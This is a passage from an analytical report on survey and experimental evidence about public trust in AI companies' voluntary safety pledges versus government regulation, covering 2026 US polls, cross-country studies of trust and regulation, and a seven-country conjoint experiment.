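Nearly all of these questions are about what people want, but Just Capital, a nonprofit, asked whether a particular action by AI companies would change how much people trusted them. *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) describes Just Capital's online survey of 1,000 adults on August 18, 2026. In the survey, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully. About half (51%) said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, including 18% of all adults surveyed who said it would do so by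 a lot, and 55% said it would increase their trust in AI models themselves.

A pause costs a company revenue, so the theory of costly signals predicts that it will be more convincing than another pledge. The result fits that prediction. So does the fact that 31% of the people who opposed a pause said it would still raise their trust in the companies, since they presumably weren't just expressing support for the policy.

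Still, most of the people who reported an effect said their trust would rise only a little. Among those who said a pause would make no difference, 43% explained that it wouldn't change their distrust of AI. This is roughly what the earlier worked example implies for an observer who starts out very doubtful. But respondents were predicting their own reactions to a hypothetical event, which people aren't especially good at. Supporters of a pause may also have said it would raise their trust simply to endorse it. And Just Capital asked about a pause in AI development generally, so the results don't show whether one company would gain anything by stopping alone.

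There was little agreement in the same survey on who should monitor AI safety. A federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration was the most popular choice, but only 23% chose it. Another 18% chose an industry coalition of AI technology leaders, 13% chose an international board of industry experts, and 20% weren't sure. Among people who use AI every day, 29% chose the industry coalition. These daily users were also more likely than the public as a whole to support a pause (78% against 72%). They seem more open both to slowing the industry down and to letting it supervise itself. The two views are consistent, but they don't fit the usual picture of trusting enthusiasts and distrustful critics.

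### Distrust of the government

Americans who turn from the companies to the government do not do so because they approve of its record on AI. An October 2026 AP-NORC poll, described in an Associated Press report that Fortune ran as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on AI. Few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

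Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that in a survey of October 1–5, 32% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans more, and 44% trusted neither or didn't know. That last share was 20% for immigration and 26% for jobs and the economy. Some of the 44% must be people who haven't yet connected AI with party politics, so the figure overstates active distrust.

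People who disapprove of the government's record may think it can't regulate AI well, which gives them no obvious reason to prefer its rules to a company's, or they may think it could regulate AI and has chosen not to. A science teacher in Utah quoted by the Associated Press took the second view, complaining that the government was letting the companies do whatever they liked. There is some evidence that many others share her view. *Trump and AI* (2026), which reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 76% said they put safety ahead of innovation, while 55% thought Trump did the reverse. It also found that 52% disapproved of his AI policy and 19% approved.

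This would explain why about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while two-thirds disapproved of what the president was doing. It would also explain the appeal of a "bipartisan government agency" in the Harvard CAPS/Harris question, since the phrase suggests a part of government where the politicians people dislike have less influence. But none of these pollsters asked directly whether respondents thought a federal agency would be competent, which would be the most useful thing to know before recommending one. The surveys that Dreksler and colleagues reviewed suggest that many might have said no.

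### How the parties changed places

Republicans have become more likely than Democrats to have confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had this confidence. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. These shifts largely offset each other, so the overall figure barely moved and stood at 46%. The latest wave covered 5,154 adults, surveyed between July 5 and August 1.

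The question was about AI itself, and some respondents may have been thinking of chatbots rather than the companies behind them. Republicans were also the most trusting group when Gallup asked about businesses, though their trust had fallen from 41% to 35% by 2026. The reversal may have occurred because the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, and people feel better about a powerful technology when their own side holds the presidency. The timing fits, but the Rutgers figures can't separate this effect from other changes over the same period, such as how close the companies appeared to be to the new administration.

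If baseline trust follows the party in power, the credibility of a commitment that companies sign at the White House may depend on who is president. The commitment might reassure the president's supporters and put off his opponents, regardless of its terms.

Yet Democrats and Republicans differed less on regulation than on confidence in AI. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated, a gap of 5 points, compared with 12 points on confidence. Among AIPI's likely voters, Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to favor government-led standards (67% to 61%), while Republicans were slightly more likely to favor a formal review before release (66% to 64%). In the Gallup survey with SCSP, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep safety rules even if development slowed.

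A majority of Republicans were confident in AI and a majority wanted it strictly regulated, so some must have held both views. Distrust of AI or its makers may therefore not be the only reason people want rules. Some may see rules as a normal condition for using a powerful technology, as they are in air travel. If so, a company that won the public's trust would probably still face demand for regulation.

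Republicans also don't automatically support Trump's AI policy. In the mid-September poll, 77% of Republican likely voters approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Another 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure, so opinion could still move in either direction.

### How much weight the answers can bear

Several of these polls come from organizations with something to gain from the results. AIPI designed its own questionnaire and published the findings with "safety majority" in the title. Just Capital offers companies a product that compares their disclosures with public expectations, so it benefits from the message that companies can build trust by acting. Anthropic asked respondents to judge a group of companies that included Anthropic itself. That interest makes its main result more believable, since an AI company has no reason to exaggerate how few people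 trust AI companies.

Poll results from a sponsor with an interest in the issue are worth checking against other polls, which in this case usually agree. Quinnipiac, Gallup and Verasight all found large majorities in favor of outside testing or independent standards. In 2023, AIPI also had YouGov repeat some of its questions with the same wording, and it reports that the answers were close.

Forced choices need more care, because an option's popularity depends on the alternative. In AIPI's survey, 57% of voters wanted to ban local data centers when the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, but 38% supported the same ban when the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to meet safety requirements. Similarly, the 22% support for voluntary review was measured against required review and could differ against another option. None of AIPI's six forced choices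 offered a company-led scheme with outside auditors and contractual penalties, which might have done a good deal better.

Pollsters also worry about agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with any statement. The highest figures in AIPI's report do come from agree-or-disagree items. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. That is easy to agree with, and the item included no details about how such a switch would work or what people would give up for it.

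But agreement bias can't explain the majority in favor of oversight. If it did, proposals that people could simply support or oppose would have received more support than similar proposals in a forced choice, where there is nothing to say yes to. In AIPI's survey, the single proposals got between 59% and 71%, and the forced choices between 62% and 78%. This is only a rough test because the proposals weren't identical, but the difference is the opposite of what agreement bias would produce.

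Some of the differences between polls come from whether respondents could say they didn't know. Verasight found 89% in favor of independent review and 11% opposed, with nobody unsure. AIPI found 71% in favor of mandatory safety testing before release and 13% against, while 16% gave neither answer. Among people who took a side, support in AIPI's poll was about 85%, so the difference in answer options explains most of the gap between the two polls.

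The samples also differ. AIPI recruited from opt-in online panels and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. Just Capital, whose sample was also not random, takes the stricter view that no sampling error can be calculated for such a sample. The bigger danger with a volunteer panel is that its members differ from other people in ways that weighting by age or education doesn't correct. In an online survey about AI, it would be surprising if they didn't differ at all. Rutgers, which also used a nonprobability sample, tried to address this by weighting for internet use, among other things. These problems are unlikely to reverse a 65–22 result, but a difference of three or four points between two such polls means very little.

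### Opinions about people nobody has heard of

The most serious difficulty is that many respondents know little about the companies they are judging. In an August 2026 survey of 18- to 34-year-olds by CNBC and Generation Lab, more than three in four did not trust Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to act responsibly with AI, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). About 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Yet in the Navigator survey five or six weeks later, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65% with Altman, and only 12% viewed Amodei unfavorably.

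Young adults may well know more about AI executives than older adults do, but hardly enough to close that gap. Most of the young people who said they didn't trust Amodei had probably never formed a view of him. People might naturally say they don't trust a stranger who runs an AI company, which would explain why the least famous of the three men got the worst score. If that is right, the CNBC figure measures baseline trust in the industry rather than trust in Amodei himself. A company that had behaved better than its competitors would get no credit in such a poll, because respondents couldn't tell it apart from the others.

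Respondents' confidence is a poor guide to their knowledge of AI. In the Rutgers survey, 59% of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works, but they averaged 48% when judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, about what they would have scored by guessing. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

The polls are still useful despite this kind of ignorance. A voter can have a sensible opinion on whether companies should test their own products without knowing who Amodei is, just as she can want drug trials without knowing the names of drug company executives. Her preference for independent checks may even be a reasonable response to knowing that she can't judge the companies herself. But the polls don't show whether the public has examined the companies' promises and found them inadequate, and most people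 have almost certainly never read one.

### Polls after the White House accord

In a Quinnipiac poll published on September 30, 2026, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in AI company leaders, and 86% wanted independent standards. 최 compared these results with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the agreement on self-regulation that Trump had just announced. But the interviews ended on September 27, two days before the accord was signed, so the poll doesn't show how Americans reacted to its specific voluntary commitments.

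Navigator came closest to asking about the companies' promise. Its survey began two days after the signing, and 59% of respondents said they had heard little or nothing about Trump's AI summit with the companies or the executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". But Americans were paying attention to AI. In the same survey, 83% were hearing news about it, and in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. The companies' warning about their own technology seems to have reached more people than their promise to control it, though the two polls worded their questions differently.

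Opinion of AI in general improved around this time. Navigator found 46% favorable and 45% unfavorable in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. Among men aged 55 and over, opinion moved from 10 points net unfavorable to 12 points net favorable, though a swing that large in one subgroup is partly noise from a small sample. Because so many people were unaware of the summit, it would be rash to credit the accord for the overall improvement.

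In November, more than a month after the accord, Pew Research Center found that 33% of adults had confidence in technology leaders. Pew did not ask about the accord these leaders had signed, so the figure is compatible with the accord having slightly raised or lowered trust, or gone unnoticed.

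## Trust, political culture and the demand for rules in different countries

American polls can't show how trust affects the demand for rules in general, because they cover only one country, and its public is unusually distrustful. People often assume that the less trusting a public is, the more it needs enforcement rather than promises. Well before any company made pledges about AI, economists found a pattern that seems to support this assumption.

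### Distrust and the demand for regulation

Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, compared up to 57 countries. They measured distrust with the World Values Survey, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful in dealing with them. Their main measure of regulation was the number of steps it took to open a business legally in 1999. Countries with more distrust required more steps, and distrust alone accounted for about a third of the variation in that number. Opening a business was easier in the Nordic and English-speaking countries than around the Mediterranean and in Latin America and Africa.

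The relationship held after the economists allowed for income, education and population, and also when they measured distrust of major companies or of civil servants. Finland, Norway and Sweden are exceptions, with trusting populations but rigid employment rules, and the correlation disappears among poor countries.

People who distrust their neighbors often distrust officials too, yet they want to give officials more power. Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model in which some people are "civic" and the rest are not. Uncivic people harm others when they go into business, for instance by polluting or selling dangerous goods. Everyone votes on whether starting a business should require an official's permission. The officials come from the same population, so they are no more honest than anyone else, and they can't tell which applicants are civic. Civic officials refuse everybody, while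 uncivic officials sell permits, which only uncivic applicants will buy.

Suppose each business produces between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and each uncivic business does damage of 2. If *u* is the uncivic share of the population, the average result per person without regulation is about:

0.5 − 2*u*

With regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability *u*². The most profitable bribe for the official is 0.5, so only the more productive half of these applicants pay it. They produce 0.75 on average and do damage of 2, which makes the average result per person:

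*u*² × 0.5 × (0.75 − 2) = −0.625*u*²

| Uncivic share of the population | Result without regulation | Result with corrupt regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 100% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

With these numbers, people are better off with regulation when more than about 27% of them are uncivic. The officials are still corrupt, but the bribes and refusals keep out many businesses that would have done more harm than good. The economists sum up the attitude as "Government is bad, but business is worse."

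The model also explains why countries might stay as they are. Where bribery is normal, people benefit from learning how to give and take bribes, so distrust and heavy regulation sustain each other. In countries where most people are civic, people see little reason to regulate, and trust survives.

Individual answers to the World Values Survey fit this fairly well. People who had no confidence in major companies were more likely to want the government to take more responsibility for people's welfare. Having no confidence in civil servants made no clear difference. If the same is true of AI, people who doubt officials may still want AI companies to be regulated.

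A company's non-binding pledge would change nothing in this model, because a distrustful public would ignore it and ask for state control, while a trusting public would hardly have needed it. Applying the model to AI is an extrapolation, since the data concern ordinary businesses in the 1990s and the regulation in the model is a crude ban that officials can waive for a bribe. An AI safety law could instead require tests that a careful company would pass.

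### Telling cause from effect

Distrust may lead people to demand rules, but rules may also create distrust by giving officials opportunities to take bribes. Dishonest companies may also cause both. A correlation across countries between distrust and regulation is compatible with all three explanations.

Pinotti (2009), in *Trust and Regulation*, compared people within each of 32 European countries, using a survey that asked them to choose a point on a ten-point scale between giving firms more freedom and having the state control them more effectively. People in the same country live under the same laws, so differences in the law can't explain why their answers differ. People who trusted others had about 15% lower odds of preferring more control. When Pinotti pooled everyone without accounting for country, the estimated effect of trust was about twice as large, which suggests that much of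 the pooled relationship came from other differences between countries.

Trust in politicians, civil servants and the courts did not explain the result. This is better evidence than a comparison of national averages, but it doesn't prove that distrust causes the demand for regulation. Being cheated by a company, for example, could make someone both less trusting and more likely to want regulation.

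Pinotti also found that trust mattered more in poorer countries and, once he allowed for income, in countries with less corrupt officials and more effective governments. Distrustful people may prefer a corrupt regulator to none, but their distrust seems more likely to make them demand regulation when they can expect the regulator to do its job.

Across countries, each extra percentage point of trust was associated with about 2% fewer steps to open a business. Pinotti conceded that he couldn't rule out reverse causation. In the published version, *Trust, regulation and market failures* (2012), he argued that the causation runs mainly from people's worries about business to their demand for government intervention. Part of his case is that heavily regulated countries have more pollution and more unofficial business, which makes regulation look useless or harmful, but heavier regulation was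 no longer associated with worse outcomes once he controlled for trust. He found the same when he compared countries by population, which he used because larger countries tend to have more rules for reasons that have little to do with trust.

Aghion and colleagues think that causation runs in both directions, and they looked at what happened when the socialist countries of Europe suddenly gave up most state control. By 2006, 81% of households in these countries said that corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000 distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 percentage points more there than in the richer market economies, and so did support for government ownership of business, though by a less certain margin. But distrust of other people in general rose only slightly more, and the difference could easily be chance. So much else changed in these countries that it is hard to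 credit any of this to regulation alone. The evidence that distrust creates a demand for rules seems stronger to me than

 the evidence that rules create distrust.

### Whose word people accept

Economists treat trust as something a country has more or less of. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, argues that countries also differ in the kind of assurance their publics expect. In *Civic Epistemologies*, she uses the title term for the culturally specific ways in which a public expects the state to produce, test and use expert knowledge.

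Jasanoff (2005), in *In the democracies of DNA*, compared how Britain, Germany and the United States regulated biotechnology. One of her cases is abortion. By the time she wrote, all three countries allowed it in the early months of pregnancy on more or less liberal terms, but they had justified this very differently:

- In the United States, the Supreme Court had recognized a woman's constitutional right to an abortion, and the arguments took the form of lawsuits.
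- In Britain, the law required the consent of two doctors. When Parliament cut the time limit from 28 weeks to 24, it followed a firm medical consensus, and there was hardly any public debate about women's rights or the status of the embryo.
- In Germany, the Constitutional Court held that the embryo had full human dignity from the start. Abortion remained a crime, with exceptions for women who had received counseling and a certificate that they had met the legal requirements.

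These cases suggest that Americans expect to settle such a question through open public dispute, the British are more willing to leave it to respected professionals, and Germans want a legal principle and a formal procedure for applying it. If the same habits carry over to AI, a company's pledge would need different support in each country. An American might believe it if opponents could challenge the company in court, a Briton if respected independent scientists vouched for it, and a German if an official body certified that the company had met a legal standard.

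Jasanoff also argues that regulators assessed the safety of individual biotechnology products, while many citizens wanted a say in what the technology was for. A promise to test AI models could fail to win trust for a similar reason, because better tests do little to address the concerns of people who object to building very powerful AI at all.

The theory is harder to test than the economists' model, because one can attribute almost any national reaction to culture after the fact. It also concerns the state's use of expertise rather than companies' promises. *Regulatory diversity*, a review of Jasanoff's work in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that policymakers everywhere invoked science to support the approach they had chosen. According to STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, Jasanoff left open how to deal with variation within countries and how many civic epistemologies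 there are.

### What surveys find about AI

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the best collection of international figures, drawn from surveys by several organizations. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 73% in Malaysia, compared with 32% in Japan and 31% in the United States, the lowest of all.

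Average trust in companies was similar. Across the same countries, 48% of respondents trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. But protecting data is a much more familiar task than controlling a dangerous model.

A separate survey by Ipsos and Google asked people whether they would rather advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or protect affected industries through regulation. The table shows the results beside those on trust.

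| Country | Trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly | Put protecting industries through regulation first |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 47% |
| India | 65% | 54% |
| Germany | 49% | 37% |
| Great Britain | 39% | 46% |
| Japan | 32% | 33% |
| United States | 31% | 44% |

Japan and the United States have almost the same level of trust in government but differ by 11 points on regulation. Singaporeans trust their government far more than people in either country do, and they are more inclined than the Japanese to put regulation first. Across the 19 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the two answers is only about 0.1, so trust in government barely predicts the choice. This isn't a strong test, because someone who wants strict safety rules might still choose science over protecting industries. But the result doesn't support the idea that publics with little trust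 in government are the most or the least keen on regulation.

Some rules are popular almost everywhere. In the Ipsos survey, 79% of respondents said that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, and people in all 30 countries broadly shared this view.

In the spring of 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. People tended to trust their own country most. A median of 53% trusted the EU, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Within the EU, trust in the bloc was relatively high in Germany and the Netherlands and low in Greece and Italy. In the United States, 43% trusted the EU, almost as many as the 44% who trusted the American government.

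People may therefore put some faith in a regulator they did not elect. If a company operates worldwide, a foreign authority's approval might reassure customers who doubt their own government. Pew didn't test this, because its question asked respondents to rate governments rather than particular approvals.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, mainly about AI at work. Among employees, 53% said they trusted AI for work. The figure was between 40% and 48% in most North American and European countries, and much higher in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where more than 80% used AI regularly. These figures are weak evidence about trust in safety promises, because an employee can trust a tool without trusting the company that made it. The survey was also online and overrepresented educated city dwellers in Nigeria, although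 the researchers report that the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education.

### Trust and support for regulation within one country

Comparisons between individuals give a clearer picture than national averages. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The survey measured trust in the government, AI companies and AI itself, along with support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced forms of AI, such as those smarter than humans.

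In an analysis that considered these kinds of trust together, support for a slowdown was lower among people who trusted AI companies more and higher among people who trusted the government more. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) in trust in companies went with a fall of 0.27 standard deviations in support for a slowdown, while the same increase in trust in the government went with a rise of 0.23. The pattern for support for a ban was the same but weaker.

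The finding on companies fits the economists' account well, but the finding on government depends on what one holds constant. On the simplest measure of trust in government, people with more trust were less supportive of a slowdown, with a correlation of about −0.28. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, which makes them less worried about AI. Trust in the government went with more support for a slowdown only among people with similar trust in companies and in AI.

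Two of the three questions in the government measure were also about power rather than trust. They asked whether governments could regulate AI development and whether they could enforce the rules effectively. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the effect on support for a slowdown fell from 0.23 to 0.09. So believing that regulation would work may matter more than trusting the government. This resembles Pinotti's finding that distrust produces more demand for control where governments are effective.

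Perceived risk from AI predicted support for a slowdown or a ban more strongly than any kind of trust did. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with a rise of 0.49 in support for a slowdown and 0.59 in support for a ban. Once the researchers controlled for perceived risk, trust in companies no longer had a clear relationship with support for a ban. People who trust the companies may be less likely to support a ban because they see less danger.

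Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who trust AI companies may expect them to adopt safeguards voluntarily. That is plausible, but their survey included no questions about voluntary safeguards. It also took place before the White House commitments of July 2023 could have had much influence, and a survey at a single point in time can't establish causation.

### Whether trusting countries can do without enforcement

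Sweden has high trust between citizens, but it still enforces rules on companies rather than relying on their good intentions. In the 1990 wave of the World Values Survey, Swedes were the least distrustful of the populations that Aghion and colleagues compared. Sweden also has rigid employment rules, and as an EU member it applies the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, including manipulative systems and the indiscriminate scraping of facial images from the internet.

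Sweden makes it easy to open a business, which fits the claim, and it did not write the AI Act alone. But if a trusting country can regulate lightly in one area and heavily in another, its level of trust explains little about how much it regulates. Swedes' trust in each other also doesn't extend far to the government's handling of AI. Only 46% trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly, which is below the international average.

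Singapore seems to fit the claim better. Its people have the highest trust in their government on AI, and Bullock and colleagues describe "regulatory sandboxes" in which the government lets companies test AI services on a small scale. Sandboxes are less restrictive than a ban, but the government still sets the terms and monitors the results. Singaporeans may accept them because they expect the government to step in if something goes wrong. In that case, their trust depends partly on enforcement and is not a substitute for it.

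A theoretical paper, *Regulation, trust and corporate social responsibility*, gives a reason why regulation and trust might go together. If a regulator punishes a company for letting its customers down, customers can trust the company more safely, and the company has more reason to behave responsibly beyond what the law requires. This runs against the pattern Aghion and colleagues found, but both could be true if badly enforced rules damage trust and well-enforced ones support it.

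Japan counts against the other half of the claim, that low trust in government leads to strict rules. Only 32% of Japanese adults trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, yet Bullock and colleagues report that the government was leaning toward soft regulation, to avoid restricting new technology too strongly and too early. The public also showed little sign of preferring regulation to innovation, since only 33% put protecting industries first.

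This doesn't show that soft rules are enough. Low trust may mean the Japanese public is dissatisfied with them, or people may distrust the government too much to want it to write stricter ones. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, Japanese employees were among the least likely to report that their employers supported AI training, and had less confidence in how their employers governed the technology. None of these surveys measured whether people in Japan believed the companies' promises or whether the companies had kept them.

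Another problem with the claim is that what makes people believe a promise won't necessarily make a company keep it. A trusting public may ask for less enforcement but need it just as much, because it is less likely to catch a careless company.

### Why country averages cannot settle the matter

The relationship between trust and support for enforcement can run in opposite directions across countries and within them. For example, distrustful people might support enforcement more than trusting people do in each of two countries. In the first, 70% of people are trusting, and enforcement is supported by 50% of them and 80% of the distrustful, or 59% of the population. In the second, only 30% are trusting, but a history of bad government has made everyone more skeptical of enforcement. It is supported by 30% of the trusting and 60% of the distrustful, or 51% of the population. Comparing only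 the national averages would suggest that trust increases the demand for enforcement, although it reduces it within each country.

Trust in governments to regulate AI can vary widely even between countries that share the same main AI law. EU members share the AI Act, but trust in their own governments to regulate AI responsibly ranged from 33% in Hungary to 61% in Poland.

The figures are also less exact than they look. In spring 2025, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, while Pew found that 44% did. Ipsos asked about regulating AI responsibly and Pew about regulating it effectively. A difference in wording or method that moves one country by 13 points could easily reorder several countries in the middle of a ranking. People in different countries may also use the same answers differently. When Ipsos and Google asked about using AI for companionship,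 18% of Japanese respondents said they didn't know, nearly double the international average. Some of Japan's low trust may therefore be reluctance to commit to an answer.

There is also less research than the number of surveys suggests. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that 28.3% covered the United States, while only 10.4% compared several countries. Most studies were surveys, and about one in eight was a survey experiment. Experiments are better suited to this question because researchers can show people in different countries the same promise with and without a penalty and compare their responses. A recent conjoint experiment in seven countries took this approach with proposals for governing AI.

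## Experiments on company rules and government rules

In an ordinary poll, people can support safety, innovation, government oversight and freedom for companies all at once, but a conjoint experiment makes them choose. Researchers describe two proposals that differ in several features and ask which one the respondent prefers. A computer picks the features at random, so if people choose proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature must be the reason, unless the difference is due to chance.

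In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method to find out what kind of AI regulation people want and who they think should write it. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

### One comparison from the experiment

Each proposal had three features. In the example that Lundgren and Tallberg give, a respondent sees roughly this:

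| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

The respondent picks one proposal and then rates each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). She may pick Proposal 1 because she wants safety, prefers the government or likes national rules, and a single choice can't show which. But each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. In some of them, technology firms would write the safety rules. With 128,151 choices in all, the researchers could separate the effects of the proposals' features.

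The main measure is how often people chose a proposal with a given feature. If the feature made no difference, the figure would be 50%. People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of roughly 12 points. The gap between government and technology firms was about 3 points, as was the gap between international and national rules.

These gaps understate people's preferences because the two proposals often shared a feature. About 43% of the time, for example, both came from the government or both from technology firms, so respondents could not show which author they preferred. With a correction for this, people picked safety over innovation about 61% of the time, but they picked the government over technology firms only slightly more than half the time (52% or 53%).

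People cared much more about what a rule was for than about who wrote it. The estimates imply that they would choose a national safety rule written by technology firms about 53% of the time, and a national innovation rule written by the government about 44% of the time. Proposals from the government received an average rating of about 4.7 and those from technology firms about 4.6, on a scale where 4 is neutral, so the public in these countries mildly supports both.

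Some of this closeness is noise from careless answers, which pull every result toward 50%. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and people chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. Preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check. The preference for government also grew during the survey. Compared with the first set of questions, it was 4 points larger in the second set and 3 points larger in the third, which implies almost no gap in the first. People may have worked out what they thought as they went along, or the repetition may have drawn their attention to a feature they would otherwise have ignored.

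### Where people prefer the government

The seven countries disagree in a way that their average doesn't show. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, and a minus sign means that people leaned toward technology firms.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.3 (unclear) | 10.5 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 |
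| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| India | 3.0 (unclear) | 1.6 (unclear) |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means the gap could easily be due to chance. South Africa's lean toward firms is larger than Brazil's but less certain, partly because the sample included few people with little education, so the researchers had to weight their answers heavily.

Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government and the weakest preference for safety. People can therefore want the government in charge without wanting strict safety rules, although discussions of AI policy often treat the two as one attitude. People in China may also be reluctant to choose anyone over the government, even in an anonymous survey.

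Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to company rules because people look for alternatives where the state is less well equipped to govern a complex technology. This would fit Pinotti's earlier finding that distrustful people demand more state control where government works well. But the experiment didn't test this explanation, and respondents in both countries leaned toward firms only in the questions about the workplace, not in those about policing or warfare.

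Across all seven countries, people preferred government rules to company rules by 4.6 points for AI in policing and 3.4 points for AI in warfare, but had no clear preference for AI at work. Company rules may seem more natural at work because employers are the main users of AI there. None of these three subjects is close to safety testing, which is most of what AI companies have promised.

### Trust and the demand for rules

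Before showing respondents the proposals, Lundgren and Tallberg asked how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.3 out of 7, with country averages ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. If distrust drives demand for rules, as in the economists' theory in the previous section, people with little confidence in technology firms should have agreed most strongly.

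After allowing for age, education, country and several attitudes, people with high confidence in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher than people with low confidence. People with high confidence in the government scored 0.12 points higher than those with low confidence. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. By comparison, seeing AI as a risk rather than an opportunity was associated with a score 0.63 points higher. In a second analysis, which considered only whether people agreed at all, those with high confidence in technology firms had about 30% higher odds of agreeing that AI requires regulation, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

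People who distrust technology firms tend to see AI as riskier, and people who see AI as risky want it regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with similar views of the risk, so their analysis may have removed the effect that distrust has through perceived risk. But the simple correlations, which hold nothing constant, don't support the theory either. Support for regulation has a correlation of 0.04 with confidence in technology firms and 0.06 with confidence in the government. Both are close to zero, and neither is negative. These correlations mix differences between countries with differences within them, so a negative relationship could still exist inside some countries.

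A better defense of the theory is that the survey question was broad. Someone can agree that AI "requires regulation" while imagining anything from a labeling rule to a ban. Bullock and colleagues asked Americans about slowing AI development and found more support among people who trusted AI companies less. Distrust may affect how strict people want the rules to be, even if it doesn't affect whether they want any. In addition, the economists mainly measured trust in other people, not in companies. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about trust in companies but did not include it in their analysis of support for regulation.

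Even with these defenses, the result counts against the common argument that people demand regulation because AI companies have failed to earn their trust. In this survey, people who trusted technology firms wanted AI regulated about as much as people who didn't. This also fits the American polls, where majorities of Republicans were both confident in AI and in favor of strict regulation.

Trust seemed to influence whom people wanted to write the rules. Respondents with more confidence in their government preferred government rules more strongly, and those with more confidence in technology firms preferred them less strongly. But even the half of respondents with more confidence in technology firms slightly preferred the government. A company that gained more trust might narrow the gap, but based on these answers, it has little reason to expect that people would then want it to write its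 own rules.

The researchers had not planned these last comparisons, and they made many of them, so some of the results may be flukes. The two kinds of trust are also correlated (0.44), which makes their effects hard to separate. The same caution applies to the finding that better-informed people preferred government more strongly. Respondents counted as well informed if they answered three easy questions correctly, which only about 23% did. One question asked them to pick out Anthropic as an AI company from a list that also included the shipping company Maersk and the insurer Allianz.

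### Who writes a rule and whether it binds

The experiment varied who would develop the regulation, but not whether compliance was mandatory. Respondents read in the introduction that some proposals involved "private self-regulation by technology firms", and none of the proposals mentioned inspections, penalties or a right to withdraw. Some respondents may have imagined an industry code that every firm had to follow, and others a promise on a company's website. The results therefore don't show how people would feel about a company rule with an outside auditor and a fine.

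This may explain why the American result differs so much from some polls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, respondents preferred required government review to voluntary review by a wide margin. In the conjoint experiment, Americans chose the government over technology firms only about 52% or 53% of the time when the two competed. Like the experiment, though, Gallup's survey with SCSP found a near tie, in its case between government rules and a shared set of company rules.

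Together, these results suggest that Americans care less about who writes the rules than about whether companies can ignore them. The surveys differ in so many other ways that this is only a plausible guess. Researchers could test it cheaply by adding a fourth feature to the same experiment, with some rules optional and others carrying a penalty.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which they describe as innovation-oriented, market-led and national, is the least consistent with what the public wants. That is fair for the approach as a whole, but most of the mismatch comes from putting innovation ahead of safety. Relying on companies instead of the government accounts for much less of it, even among Americans.

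Respondents also answered the trust questions after making nine choices between proposals, many of which required choosing between the government and technology firms as rule-maker. Someone who had just picked the government several times might report more confidence in it to seem consistent, which could exaggerate the link between trust and the choice of rule-maker. The question order is less likely to explain why trust did not predict support for regulation, since making the choices first would not obviously hide such a link.

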